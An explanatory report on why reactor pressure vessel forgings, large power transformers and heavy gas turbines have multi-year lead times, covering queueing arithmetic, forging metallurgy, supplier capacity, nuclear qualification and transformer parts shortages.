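# Heavy components with long lead times: reactor forgings, large transformers and gas turbines as limits on industrial growth

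## What is a long-lead component, and what does the wait consist of?

A long-lead component is a part that takes so long to arrive that the buyer has to order it well before the rest of the project is ready, often several years ahead. Most parts of a power station or a factory are available from many suppliers within weeks or months, but a few come from a small number of plants worldwide. Among these, nuclear reactor forgings, large power transformers and heavy gas turbines matter especially for electricity supply. Even if AI systems and robots could one day do most industrial work, the wait for such parts might still limit how fast factories and power stations could multiply.

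A reactor pressure vessel is the thick-walled steel container that holds a reactor's core. Manufacturers assemble it from large rings and domed heads, which a press shapes from hot steel ingots. This shaping, called forging, closes voids in the metal and refines its grain. *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*, a survey of manufacturers by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the largest vessels from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' Kobe works at 590 tonnes.

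A large power transformer raises the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, or lowers it near the users. These transformers are usually rated for at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 100 megawatts, and the biggest weigh several hundred tonnes. A heavy gas turbine burns natural gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The largest produce several hundred megawatts each.

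### The parts of the wait

Lead time is the time from placing a firm order to delivery. It begins with queue time, while the plant works on earlier orders. Cycle time is the time the item then spends in production. Testing and transport come last. Forging makers use ultrasound to check the steel for hidden flaws, and transformer makers apply voltages well above those of normal service. An object of several hundred tonnes travels by ship, barge or special rail wagon, and the last stretch of road may need permits and reinforced bridges.

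Even aircraft castings and forgings, which are much smaller, take from six months to more than 18 months to produce, depending on the part, its size, the metal and the process, according to the consultancy BCG. A late purchase order or a quality fault can add a year or more. Reactor vessels take longer still. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which buys forgings and turns them into finished vessels, aimed to cut the time for one vessel from three years to two while it expanded its works, according to the World Nuclear Association. This target suggests that the company thought it could remove about a third of its cycle time through changes to floor space, tools and organisation.

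Raw materials also have lead times. BCG put the wait at about nine months for titanium and 70 to 80 weeks for one steel alloy with a single maker. The wait for materials adds nothing to the total if the plant buys its metal while the customer's order is still in the queue, but it can add its full length if the customer orders late.

### Backlog and output

Backlog means firm orders that a supplier has not yet delivered. It gives a quick estimate of the queue:

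queue time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

In a hypothetical example, a plant has 50 units on order, has started none of them, and finishes 10 a year. A customer who orders today waits five years for work to start, then another year while the unit is made. The lead time is therefore six years, not counting testing and transport.

If the plant doubles its output to 20 units a year, the queue halves to two and a half years. Each unit still takes a year to make, so the lead time falls from six years to three and a half. Doubling output again reduces it to two and a quarter years. Adding more production lines can shorten the queue further, but it can't bring the lead time below one year.

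Speeding up a step shortens the lead time most when other orders are waiting for that step. If the plant halves its cycle time but still finishes only 10 units a year, the lead time drops from six years to five and a half. But suppose ten assembly bays limit output, and each unit occupies one for a full year. Cutting that to six months lets the plant finish 20 units a year, so the queue and the cycle time both halve and the lead time falls to three years.

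The estimate is a version of Little's Law, a basic result about queues. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* states that in manufacturing, work in progress equals exit rate times lead time. A works that finished four reactor vessels a year and spent three years on each would have about twelve in progress at once. The text *Little's Law* illustrates the general rule with a wine cellar, where the average number of bottles equals the average rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. The rule holds even if the owner does not drink the oldest bottle first. A supplier that moves a favoured customer up the queue therefore makes others wait longer, and the average wait does not change.

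The estimate is rough partly because the law covers both waiting and production. If 10 of the plant's 50 undelivered units were already on the shop floor, the five years would consist of four years in the queue and one in production. The error is never larger than the cycle time, so it matters little when the queue is long.

A bigger problem is that the law assumes a steady state, in which orders arrive about as fast as the plant fills them. In a boom, orders arrive faster. If customers order 15 units a year from a plant that finishes 10, the backlog grows by five units a year, and a customer who orders a year later waits six months longer. Dividing the backlog by current output can also overstate the wait if the plant is expanding. A plant that finishes 10 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 20 a year after that clears a backlog of 50 in three and a quarter years, not five.

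Published order books also need care because some totals combine firm orders with slot reservations, which are paid claims on a future place in the production schedule that the customer can later turn into a firm order. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported in July that the American turbine maker GE Vernova had 53 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbine equipment in its backlog and another 63 GW in slot reservations, and expected to reach an output of 20 GW a year that summer. At that rate, the firm orders amount to less than three years of work, or nearly six with the reservations included. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer, described the full 116 GW as orders, with deliveries now scheduled for 2031. Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026) put the combined total at 122 GW by late October.

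Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different things. A new buyer also has to queue behind the reservations, at least until some holders drop out. Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the quarter that Turbomachinery Magazine covered, so many of the reservations are serious. Backlogs in dollars are less useful for estimating the wait. GE Vernova (2025) defines its backlog as "remaining performance obligation", the work it still owes under signed contracts. That includes services as well as new equipment, so dividing it by factory output doesn't give a queue time.

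### Why production concentrates in a few plants

Much of the equipment is expensive and comes only in large sizes. The World Nuclear Association reports that making vessels for the biggest modern reactors requires, or at least favours, a press with a force of 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes that can take ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes. One such press commonly makes about four pressure vessels a year alongside other work, although it could make more. The first phase of an expansion at Japan Steel Works, the best-known supplier, cost 50 billion yen, or about $520 million. A firm that wants to make only one vessel a year still has to buy a whole press. If the world ordered eight vessels a year (again an invented number), two presses working at the common rate would meet all the demand, and the owner of a third would have to win orders away from the other two.

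Demand is also irregular. The World Nuclear Association attributes the decline of nuclear manufacturing in Europe and North America to the scarcity of new reactor projects since the 1980s. Grid equipment has had a milder version of this problem. Eva Gonzalez Isla, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* that demand was roughly flat over the past decade, that factories ran below capacity and that some closed. Forges and foundries serve several industries, so other customers can keep a plant open through such periods, but a buyer of reactor parts may then have to wait behind them.

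When a plant closes or shrinks, its skilled workers disperse. BCG found that many American foundries and forges laid off half or more of their workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A new production worker needs three to six months of training, but an engineer who can develop a process for a new part, or judge whether a small deviation is acceptable, may need five to ten years of experience or more. Transformer makers face a similar problem because they often build to project-specific designs, and Gonzalez Isla lists the time needed to train engineers for this work among the limits on expansion.

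The wait also includes qualification, the tests, audits and records by which a plant, process or part gains approval for use. In nuclear work, the best-known form is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' N-stamp, an accreditation that covers the design and fabrication of components. A plant without the approval a project requires cannot supply it, however good its steel is. Adding another approved supplier takes time and money. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Resilient Supply Chain* lists both among the obstacles for American defence companies that want to diversify, since their contracts may not leave them enough time. Buyers therefore tend to return to the plant they have already approved, which gives it the orders it needs to keep its staff and records up to standard.

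But the paperwork and audits for approval can move quickly when a country is building many reactors. The World Nuclear Association counted six Chinese manufacturers with N-stamps at the end of 2009 and 26 by October 2011. Many of the 26 make valves, motors or boilers and could not forge a vessel, so the increase doesn't show how fast heavy forging capacity can grow.

Buyers often confuse single-source and sole-source suppliers. A single-source supplier is the only one a buyer uses or has approved, even if others could in principle make the part, while a sole source is the only firm that can make it. A Federal News Network report on American defence supply chains makes this distinction, and describes how a $1 million investment helped remove a single-source weakness by opening a second facility for a component of the Abrams tank. Sole sources are harder to fix. In 2009, according to the World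 Nuclear Association, only Japan Steel Works could make the closure head of the pressure vessel for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, along with three complex parts of the reactor's steam generators. Auditing another forge would not have helped Westinghouse until one had a suitable press, the hot steel to feed it and people who knew how to use both.

### The critical path

A long lead time delays a project only if the component is on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finishing date. In a hypothetical power station project, the turbine arrives five years after the order, and the foundations and buildings take three years. Installing and starting the turbine requires both and takes another year. If the developer orders the turbine on the first day, the station is ready after six years. The turbine is on the critical path, while the builders have two years of slack,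 so they could start or finish two years late without changing the end date.

If the turbine's lead time falls to three years, the station is ready after four. If it falls to two years, the station still takes four, because the buildings now determine the finish date. Faster delivery of a component shortens a project only until some other task becomes the slowest.

Developers order these parts early so that the wait overlaps with other work. If the developer of the power station spent two years on permits and finance before ordering the turbine, the project would take eight years instead of six. A slot reservation lets the wait begin before everything else is settled, and capacity reservation contracts do something similar for transformer buyers. Reactor vendors did much the same in the last nuclear upswing. GE-Hitachi placed advance orders with Japan Steel Works, and the French company Areva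 secured large forgings under contract until at least 2016 and bought a 1.3% stake in the supplier.

A developer who orders early commits money, and often a design, to a project that may never get its permit or its loan. The early order also lengthens the queue for everyone else, including developers whose projects are closer to being ready.

### Physics, capacity and choice

In the hypothetical plant with a six-year lead time, making the part takes only one year. Part of that year is needed for cooling, because a steel ingot of several hundred tonnes has to cool slowly, and extra staff can't speed this up much.

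The five-year queue comes from a shortage of manufacturing capacity, and adding capacity involves waits of its own. Bruno Melles, who runs the transformer business at Hitachi Energy, told pv magazine that specialised factory equipment can take two to four years to procure.

Suppliers may also prefer not to expand. BCG found that casting and forging firms could have increased production but chose to take only the larger, more profitable jobs. They had hired people and built facilities based on aircraft makers' ambitious forecasts, and then that demand disappeared when Boeing halted production of the 737 Max and the pandemic hit. The head of one small foundry told BCG that he would not take that risk again without better information and firm commitments. Long-term contracts might change his mind, but they can't shorten the time an ingot takes to cool. How much of the wait for each of the three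 components is due to physics, how much to missing capacity, and how much to the suppliers' own choice?

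## Why can so few plants forge a reactor pressure vessel?

Only a few plants can pour the 500 to 600 tonnes of steel needed for the largest parts of a reactor pressure vessel, press it into shape and show that the result is sound. The hot work on each part takes days or weeks. Machining, welding and inspection take up most of the vessel's two to three years in production.

A reactor also needs forgings for its steam generators, pumps and turbine. World Nuclear News' *Strong supply chain supports new build* puts the total at around 200 complex or heavy forgings per reactor. Older reactors needed about 2,000 tonnes of forgings, according to the World Nuclear Association, while the French EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000 need about twice as much. Most of these parts don't require the largest presses, so the shortage of plants mainly affects the few largest parts. In 2016 the British company Sheffield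 Forgemasters, which had a 10,000-tonne press, said it could make 80% of the forgings for an EPR station such as Hinkley Point C in England.

### From scrap steel to ingot

*Macrosegregation in Steel Ingots* (Pickering, 2014) describes how Sheffield Forgemasters makes a vessel ring from an ingot of about 200 tonnes. Workers melt scrap in an electric arc furnace and fill two ladles with about 100 tonnes each. They then expose the steel to a vacuum, which draws out hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Hydrogen can crack thick steel as it cools, and oxygen forms small, hard inclusions. Workers also adjust the steel's composition and bring both ladles to the right temperature.

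The iron mould stands in a vacuum tank, so the steel is exposed to very little air as it falls. The crew empties the ladles one after the other, then covers the surface with a powder that gives off heat. The top stays liquid longest and feeds steel down into the ingot as the metal shrinks. The ingot is solid after about two days, and the crew lifts it out and takes it straight to a reheating furnace.

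A 600-tonne ingot would need six ladles of this size, all ready at nearly the same time. It also takes longer to freeze. A common foundry approximation, Chvorinov's rule, relates the time to the shape of the casting:

freezing time ∝ (volume ÷ surface area)²

For ingots of the same shape, freezing time grows as the two-thirds power of mass. Tripling the mass roughly doubles the time, so a 600-tonne ingot would need about four days. A works with several moulds can still start the next ingot while the previous one freezes.

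### Segregation

Molten steel contains carbon, manganese, molybdenum and other elements dissolved in iron. The first crystals to form hold less of these elements than the liquid around them, so the remaining liquid becomes steadily richer in them. This spreads alloying elements and impurities unevenly through the ingot, an effect called segregation.

Differences in composition between neighbouring crystals extend over micrometres, and a long heat treatment can remove them. But liquid and loose crystals move about as the ingot freezes, which creates differences over centimetres or metres. According to the review *Macrosegregation in Steel Ingots* (Pickering, 2013), these larger differences are practically impossible to remove because the atoms would have to travel too far. The time needed grows with the square of the distance. If a furnace could even out the steel over a tenth of a millimetre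 in one hour (an invented figure), it would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year, to do so over a centimetre.

Segregation follows a regular pattern in large ingots. Crystals poor in alloying elements sink, leaving too little of these elements at the bottom, while enriched liquid collects near the top. Some of this liquid rises through the half-frozen steel, melting part of the solid in its way and leaving narrow, enriched channels called A-segregates. Near the centre, the last crystals slump as the steel shrinks, and enriched liquid fills the gaps between them, forming V-segregates.

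Pickering's thesis gives measurements from one forging of the most widely used vessel steel. The steel as a whole contained 0.18% carbon and 0.49% molybdenum, but an A-segregate contained 0.22% carbon and 0.87% molybdenum. The segregate also had about twice as much phosphorus as the steel as a whole, and phosphorus makes steel brittle. In impact tests, samples with A-segregates sometimes broke along the boundaries between crystals. Their results also varied more than those of ordinary samples, so a designer who has to guarantee a minimum toughness must plan for the worst sample.

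The problem is worse in larger ingots because they freeze more slowly, which gives the liquid more time to move. Small test ingots therefore understate it. Cutting up a full-size ingot to inspect it is extremely expensive, and computer models were of limited help when Pickering wrote. Even a simple model of a moderately sized ingot could take weeks to run on a small computer cluster and give unreliable numbers. A forge that has poured hundreds of large ingots and kept its records has information about them that a new competitor can't easily calculate.

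Steelmakers have reduced A-segregates by using less silicon and more molybdenum in the alloy. Some works make each successive ladle slightly leaner to offset the enrichment at the top, although Pickering doubts that the layers stay separate if they are poured quickly. *Development Technology for Prevention of Macro-segregation in Casting of Steel Ingot* (Isobe, 2020) describes placing a solid core of the same steel in the centre of the mould. This reduced segregation in laboratory experiments, but an ingot of several hundred tonnes would be a much harder test.

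### Pressing and heat treatment

The crew forges the ingot only between 800 and 1,250°C, so the ingot has to go back to the furnace for long reheats between operations. The press first smooths the ingot's sides, and the crew cuts off the top and bottom. The press then squashes the ingot to about half its height, a step called upsetting, and pushes a column of steel out of the middle. It then widens the resulting ring and stretches it over a tapered steel cylinder to the right length.

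A plant needs a giant press largely for upsetting, because the force required grows with the area of hot steel being pressed. It also needs cranes and a manipulator, a machine that grips the ingot and turns it during forging. The manipulator Sheffield Forgemasters has bought for its new press can handle 450 tonnes.

More than half of the steel in an ingot may never reach the finished part. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings for Nuclear Steam Supply System* (1986) describes a vessel flange that weighed up to 238 tonnes and required a 570-tonne ingot. The discarded steel includes some of the worst in the ingot, because punching out the centre removes most of the V-segregates and the pores around them.

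A-segregates lie further out and can remain in the ring's wall. They are a particular concern where a welder later joins a nozzle to the vessel, because the enriched steel is harder and less tough. A domed head needs a solid centre, so the forge can't punch it out, and excess carbon can remain there, as happened with the vessel at Flamanville in France.

After a first round of machining, the forge heat-treats the ring to make it strong and tough. In Pickering's account, the forge holds the ring in a furnace for eight hours, quenches it in water and then tempers it for 27 hours, reheating the steel to make it less brittle. These times exclude heating up and cooling down. The furnace and quench tank must also be large enough for the part, and the 238-tonne flange was more than eight metres across.

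### Machining, cladding and welding

Inspectors check the wall with ultrasound, and a laboratory breaks samples of the steel to measure its toughness. Steelmakers regularly scrap components because of segregation, according to Pickering's review. The forge then has to start again with a new ingot and may have to wait for the press.

Some vessel makers, such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the Spanish company ENSA, machine and weld the parts but do not forge them. The maker also covers the inside of the vessel with stainless steel, as Suzuki and Sato (1992) of Japan Steel Works describe. This layer, called cladding, protects the vessel steel from corrosion by the hot water.

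Welding together the two main parts of a steam generator takes three days, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Modern Monozukuri*. A machine controls the welding torches on the outside, but a worker welds the inner seam by hand, in short shifts, at more than 150°C. The company's Kobe works also makes the internals, the structure that holds the fuel inside the reactor vessel. These take 40 months to build and have more than 500 components, which workers machine to within a tenth of a millimetre. A manufacturer can build the internals and the vessel at the same time, so the total time can be less than 40 months plus the vessel's own cycle time.

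Before delivery, the maker usually fills the vessel with water, raises the pressure above the design level and inspects the welds again. For one vessel, Japan Steel Works delivered the first of six forgings to ENSA in February 2009, and ENSA expected to finish the vessel by mid-2012, more than three years later, according to the World Nuclear Association. ENSA presumably spent part of that time waiting for the other five forgings.

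### Why vendors prefer large single pieces

A reactor vendor could use smaller ingots by splitting a large part into smaller forgings and welding them together. Vendors generally avoid this because each weld needs checks during manufacture and throughout the life of the reactor. *Current forgings and their properties for steam generator of nuclear plant*, a paper from Japan Steel Works, argues that steam generator components are structurally sounder and easier to fabricate and inspect when the nozzles and supports are part of one forging.

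Japan Steel Works has an interest in this argument because it sells large forgings, but the reasoning is sound. A single large piece does need a bigger ingot, which has more segregation, and fewer forges can make it. The need for the largest presses is therefore partly a design choice. A vendor that switched to smaller pieces would have to get the new design approved and accept more inspections for decades.

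### The plants that matter

The World Nuclear Association lists the main plants and their equipment. Its entries vary in age, so the last column gives the year or years of the main figures.

| Plant | Main presses (tonnes of force) | Largest ingot (tonnes) | Vessel sets a year | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works, Japan | two of 14,000 | 650 to 670 | 12 | 2010–2011 |
| Doosan, South Korea | 13,000 and 17,000 | 540 | about 5, uncertain | 2010 for the larger press |
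| China First Heavy Industries | 12,500 and 15,000 | 715 | 5 | 2006 for the larger press; ingot 2013 or later |
| Shanghai Electric, China | 12,000 and 16,500 | 600 | 6 | 2008–2012 |
| Erzhong, China | 12,700 and 16,000 | 650 | 5 | 2009 for the larger press |
| OMZ Izhora, Russia | 15,000, rebuilt from 12,000 | 600 | 4 or more | 2008–2011 |
| Creusot Forge, France | 11,300 and 9,000 | 500 | not given | 2014 for the smaller press |

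The figures for Japan Steel Works match those in World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book* (2011). The date of Doosan's larger press is less certain. *The Forge at Muroran* (Next Financial, 2026), an investment newsletter, puts its completion in 2017.

The yearly outputs are rough. A "set" in the association's list can also mean another major component. The three Chinese plants' outputs add up to 16 sets a year, but the association puts the total for all of China at about ten. This may be partly because the firms' work overlaps. Dongfang Electric, for example, completes vessels from forgings made by Erzhong or Japan Steel Works, so adding the plants' outputs can count the same vessel twice.

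The minimum press size for large reactor forgings isn't exact. Westinghouse says the largest AP1000 parts need a press of at least 15,000 tonnes and ingots of 350 tonnes, yet Japan Steel Works has made them with presses of 14,000 tonnes. The German forge Saarschmiede expected to be able to make every AP1000 forging with a press of 12,000 tonnes.

A plant with a large press also needs enough hot steel to forge a reactor vessel. ATI, an American company, has a 15,000-tonne press but can handle ingots of only 175 tonnes, and it mostly uses the press for closed-die forging, in which shaped dies enclose the metal. Sheffield Forgemasters has had the opposite problem. S&P Global reported in 2021 that the company could pour up to 630 tonnes of steel for a single casting, but that its largest press could forge only 300 tonnes.

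### Does one Japanese firm have a monopoly?

Japan Steel Works has claimed 80% of the world market for large nuclear forgings. In 2009 it was the only possible source of some AP1000 parts. Japan Steel Works' plant in Muroran, Hokkaido, has long been the only one in the developed world that could consistently make the largest vessel rings, according to Next Financial.

Japan Steel Works has a very large share of the capacity in the table, but not a monopoly. The six plants with published figures could make about 37 sets a year, of which Japan Steel Works accounts for 12, or roughly a third. If China's total is ten instead of 16, that share rises to almost two-fifths.

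Many buyers have fewer choices, though. A utility that rules out Chinese and Russian suppliers is left with Japan Steel Works, Doosan and Creusot. Japan Steel Works and Doosan can make 17 sets a year between them, and Japan Steel Works accounts for 12 of those, or about 70%. Including Creusot's output lowers that share further below the 80% Japan Steel Works once claimed, but it is still well over half unless Creusot makes far more than its owner planned in 2009. The monopoly claim is therefore much closer to the truth for these buyers than for the world as a whole.

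Orders have been spread more evenly than capacity. Doosan won contracts for the vessels of four AP1000 reactors in the United States and two in China, and had supplied 32 reactor vessels by mid-2017. The Russian group AEM-Technology produced three in 2020. In 2011 a manager at Japan Steel Works listed 16 forgings for the vessel and steam generators of an EPR. His company had made all 16 for the first project listed but only nine for the second, and the other seven presumably came from another forge.

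The newsletter Next Financial names Doosan as the supplier for new AP1000 projects in Bulgaria and Texas. It predicts that Creusot will make the main vessel forgings for the EPR2, France's planned successor to the EPR, with Japan Steel Works in a supporting role. The newsletter sells investment advice and recommends investing in Doosan, so its account needs some caution, but it is consistent with the earlier contracts.

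### Nuclear approval

A reactor vessel has to meet a construction code, which sets rules for the steel, welds, tests and records. The AP1000 follows the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and the EPR follows RCC-M, a French code that developed from the American one. Countries also add their own rules, as Nakamura (2011) explained on behalf of Japan Steel Works in *Differences on Requirements for Manufacturing of Forgings*. AP1000 projects in China required additional mechanical properties and many extra weld samples. France had its own order on nuclear pressure equipment, and British projects required accreditation for the test laboratory.

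Because of these differences, a forge's approval for one customer may not satisfy the next. Customers, plant owners and regulators audited Muroran 50 times between 2007 and September 2011. North American organisations carried out 17 of these audits, Japanese organisations 17 and European organisations 14. Nakamura asked regulators to bring their codes closer together and to simplify the approval of manufacturers.

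A new entrant needs an accredited quality system and written procedures for each stage, from the melt to the final inspection. It may have to make a trial forging and cut it up to prove that the steel is sound throughout. Each customer then sends its own auditors, and the entrant still has to find a first buyer. Japan Steel Works began making forgings to American nuclear standards in 1974, and by the end of 2010 it had delivered 2,118 of them for reactor vessels and steam generators. Buyers therefore have decades of test results from Japan Steel Works but only a few trial pieces from a newcomer.

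As in China, many accredited American plants could not forge a reactor vessel. The United States had about 440 facilities with N-stamps in the mid-1980s and 255 in mid-2008, but by then it could no longer make large vessels. Lehigh Heavy Forge in Pennsylvania, by contrast, had a 10,000-tonne press but did not yet have an N-stamp.

Approval depends on honest records, and two leading suppliers have had serious problems with theirs. Next Financial reports that an internal investigation at a Japan Steel Works subsidiary in Muroran found 449 cases of falsified inspection results, going back to at least 1998. Twenty of the parts were for nuclear use. Creusot Forge also had falsified documents, and its nuclear production stopped from December 2015 to January 2018. A forge with its press, steel and staff in place can therefore still be unable to deliver nuclear parts for two years, and other approved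 plants may not have room for its orders.

### Investment in 2025 and 2026

Demand at Japan Steel Works is rising again. In the six months to September 2025, orders for thermal and nuclear power products exceeded the company's forecast, according to Quartr's *The Japan Steel Works (5631) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025). Envalith, a company data service, puts the materials order backlog at 70.2 billion yen in the year to March 2026, up 21.4%. The total covers parts for fossil-fuel power stations as well as reactors, so it doesn't show how many reactor vessels are on order.

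Envalith puts capital spending for the same year at 6.3 billion yen, up 38.7%. The company budgeted 80 billion yen for its previous large expansion, which had two phases and included the second 14,000-tonne press. Current spending is modest by comparison and seems aimed at getting more from the existing presses. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's trade body, reports that the company plans to hire more workers and automate more of the Muroran plant. The company expects operating profit in its materials and engineering business to grow from 8.8 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 16 billion in fiscal 2028. Higher prices could account for some of this growth, so the forecast is little guide to how many more forgings the plant will make.

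The plan also suggests that labour now limits output more than press force does. The rating of 12 vessel sets a year dates from 2011, before orders fell after the Fukushima accident, and a plant that has to recruit may not reach it immediately.

Britain is adding a 13,000-tonne press at Sheffield Forgemasters, which the Ministry of Defence bought in 2021. About a year after the purchase, BLM Forum's *Forgemasters marks a year since acquisition by MoD* reported that the press had left Japan. Its parts, which weigh more than 8,500 tonnes, then went into storage. Builders began assembling the forge hall's steel frame only in the spring of 2026, according to Sheffield Forgemasters' *Steelwork assembly starts on UK's largest Open Die Forge* (2026). The hall will be 45 metres high, and a separate machine shop will hold 24 new machines.

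Sheffield Forgemasters (2025) announced that installation of the press should begin in July 2027 and take about 12 months. If this schedule holds, installation will finish about six years after the press was shipped. The company bought the press fairly quickly, but the building, foundations and surrounding equipment are taking much longer. The planned investment has also grown, from up to £400 million over ten years to £1.3 billion, although the later programme may include more work.

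Sheffield Forgemasters says the programme is meant for British and allied defence production. The new press could probably also make many civil reactor parts, but naval work is likely to come first.

Creusot's future workload depends heavily on the EPR2. Next Financial expects a final investment decision on the first six reactors by the end of 2026, and estimates that they will need at least 18 large vessel forgings. In 2009 Creusot's owner planned to raise output at the nearby plant that finishes Creusot's components to 2.7 EPR sets a year, up from 1.7. If an EPR2 needs about as much work as an EPR, six reactors would occupy that plant for a little over two years at the higher rate.

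No forge in North America has comparable capacity. In the 1970s both US Steel and Bethlehem Steel had 8,000-tonne presses and could handle 300-tonne ingots, which was enough for the reactors of that time. American forges have added little capacity since then, partly because they lack melt shops that could supply the largest ingots. North American Forgemasters installed a 10,000-tonne press in 2015, but it can only handle ingots of up to 170 tonnes. BWXT, the only American maker of reactor vessels, used forged blanks from Japan Steel Works when it made a replacement vessel head for the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

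Smaller forgings may also become scarce in the United States and Canada. EPRI's *Supply Chain*, a planning document from the American electricity industry's research institute, says that the two countries can produce them but predicts that advanced reactors will strain this capacity. A country that chose smaller reactors to avoid the queue for the biggest presses would still need more capacity for smaller forgings.

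## Why does a large power transformer take two to four years?

Far more companies can build a large power transformer than can forge a reactor vessel, and the work doesn't need a giant press. Building one takes about a year if the factory can start at once and has all the parts. In 2025, American buyers faced an average wait of about two and a half years, mainly because there were more orders than the factories, some of their suppliers and the trained workforce could handle. Some sources report waits of four years, which is at the upper end of the range.

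### How a transformer works

A transformer has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second, and this changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. The voltages depend on the number of turns in each coil:

output voltage ÷ input voltage = output turns ÷ input turns

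A generator that runs at 20,000 volts can feed a 400,000-volt line through a transformer with 20 times as many turns on the line side. Power is voltage times current, so the line carries a twentieth of the current it would carry at 20,000 volts. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the line loses only one four-hundredth as much power. Other transformers lower the voltage again closer to the customers.

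Engineers call the transformer beside a power station a generator step-up transformer. In most large units, cylindrical coils surround the upright legs of the core. In the less common shell design, the core surrounds the coils, which takes more steel but withstands short circuits better. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) lists a 750-MVA unit for a 765,000-volt line. The unit weighed 410 US tons (about 370 tonnes) and cost around $7.5 million in 2011, and transport and installation typically added another 25 to 30%.

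### From design to delivery

Most buyers order a large transformer to their own specification. Its designers weigh the price of copper and steel against the energy it will waste over its life, and they have to keep it small enough for the factory's cranes and the route to the site. Factories build about 1.3 transformers per design, according to an industry estimate quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy, so they build most designs only once. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from a council that advises the American president on infrastructure, names the lack of standard designs as an obstacle to automation. Before the shortage, lead times ranged from 30 to 60 weeks, according to the trade magazine POWER, and tended to be shorter for customers who regularly ordered a proven design.

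The core consists of thousands of thin steel sheets with an insulating coating. A solid block would waste far more energy, because the changing magnetic field would drive electric currents inside it. Machines cut the sheets, and workers stack them so that the joints overlap and leave almost no gaps.

While the core is being built, other workers wind the coils on a separate line. Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024), a flow chart from an American manufacturer, shows the two lines meeting when the crew lowers the coils onto the core. Skilled staff still wind the copper by hand, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), which is based on an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker. Each turn needs insulation from its neighbours, and the finished coil has to withstand the strong magnetic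 forces of a short circuit. Once the coils are in place, the crew closes the top of the core, clamps it and connects the wires inside.

The insulation is mostly paper and pressboard, which absorb water from the air. Moisture weakens them, so the factory dries the whole assembly in an oven, usually under vacuum and often for days. The steel tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the insulation starts to absorb moisture again. Workers promptly lower the assembly into the tank and fill the tank with oil, as AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* describes. The oil insulates the coils and carries their heat to radiators on the outside.

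Large factories have special halls for the final tests, where engineers check the voltage ratio and power rating and apply voltage surges like those from lightning. If the insulation fails, the crew may have to drain the oil, lift out the core and coils and rebuild part of the unit, which can take months.

For transport, the crew removes the radiators and bushings and drains the oil again. The remaining load can still weigh two or three times the 100 US tons that a railway normally carries. Moving it by rail requires a Schnabel car, a wagon in two halves that holds the transformer between them. The U.S. Department of Energy counted only about 30 such cars in North America. On the road, one transporter had 192 wheels and took up two lanes. The haulier needs a separate permit from each state along the route.

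In 2010, a large power transformer took 5 to 12 months on average from order to delivery at American factories and 6 to 16 months at foreign ones. The average wait in 2025 was about 29 months, which is 13 to 24 months longer. Production itself probably hasn't slowed much, so most of the extra time is likely spent waiting for a factory slot and for parts.

### Shortages of parts and people

The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll this silicon steel until it is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, then heat it for days so that crystals pointing along the sheet grow at the expense of the others. The aligned crystals are easy to magnetise in that direction, so the core wastes less energy. Few mills can do this well. Cuthrell (2025) reported in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* that the United States has a single producer, AK Steel.

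American tariffs have made the steel harder to buy, but manufacturers can avoid them by importing finished cores. Imported steel has carried a 50% duty since June 2025, while cores from Mexico and Canada can enter free of it under the North American trade agreement. Monthly imports of cores rose from about $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025, according to Cuthrell. *Making the connection* (2025), a survey summary from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, includes a cost model in which a small 20-MVA transformer built in the United States costs $1.41 million with imported steel and $1.36 million with an imported core. Importing cores also adds foreign factories' cutting and stacking capacity, but those factories still need the same steel.

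Wood Mackenzie also reports that manufacturers have trouble getting copper wire for the windings. Copper itself is widely available, but large transformers need wire with particular shapes and insulation, and that wire is in limited supply.

A bushing is an insulated conductor that carries current through the wall of the tank. At 400,000 volts or more it can be several metres long, and a flaw in its insulation can destroy the transformer. Manufacturers usually customise high-voltage bushings for each transformer, and few companies make them in the United States. In 2014, before the present shortage, the U.S. Department of Energy reported waits of up to five months for them. Difficulty getting bushings or other key inputs could then push the lead time for a whole transformer beyond 20 months, and in extreme cases to five years.

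In October 2026 the turbine maker GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes bushings, coils and instrument transformers, which measure high voltages and currents. dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova To Buy Trench Group For $9 Bln* (2026) reported that the sale should close in late 2027. Trench already supplies GE Vernova and has yearly revenue of $1.4 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. GE Vernova puts Trench's backlog and framework agreements at about $5 billion, or roughly three and a half years of revenue, with some of the work due in the 2030s. This figure doesn't show how long buyers wait for bushings, because it covers other products and includes agreements that may not yet be firm orders.

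The price is high for a parts maker. A year earlier, GE Vernova had agreed to pay $5.275 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec GE that it didn't own (T&D World, *GE Vernova to Acquire Remaining 50% Stake of Prolec GE*, 2025). That valued the whole company, which had about 10,000 employees, at around $10.5 billion. Trench cost almost as much, with just over 3,000 employees. The comparison is rough because share prices in the industry changed between the two deals. But GE Vernova also expects Trench to earn about 36% of its revenue as profit in 2028, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with about 16% for GE Vernova itself in the third quarter of 2026. A margin that high suggests that customers have few other suppliers.

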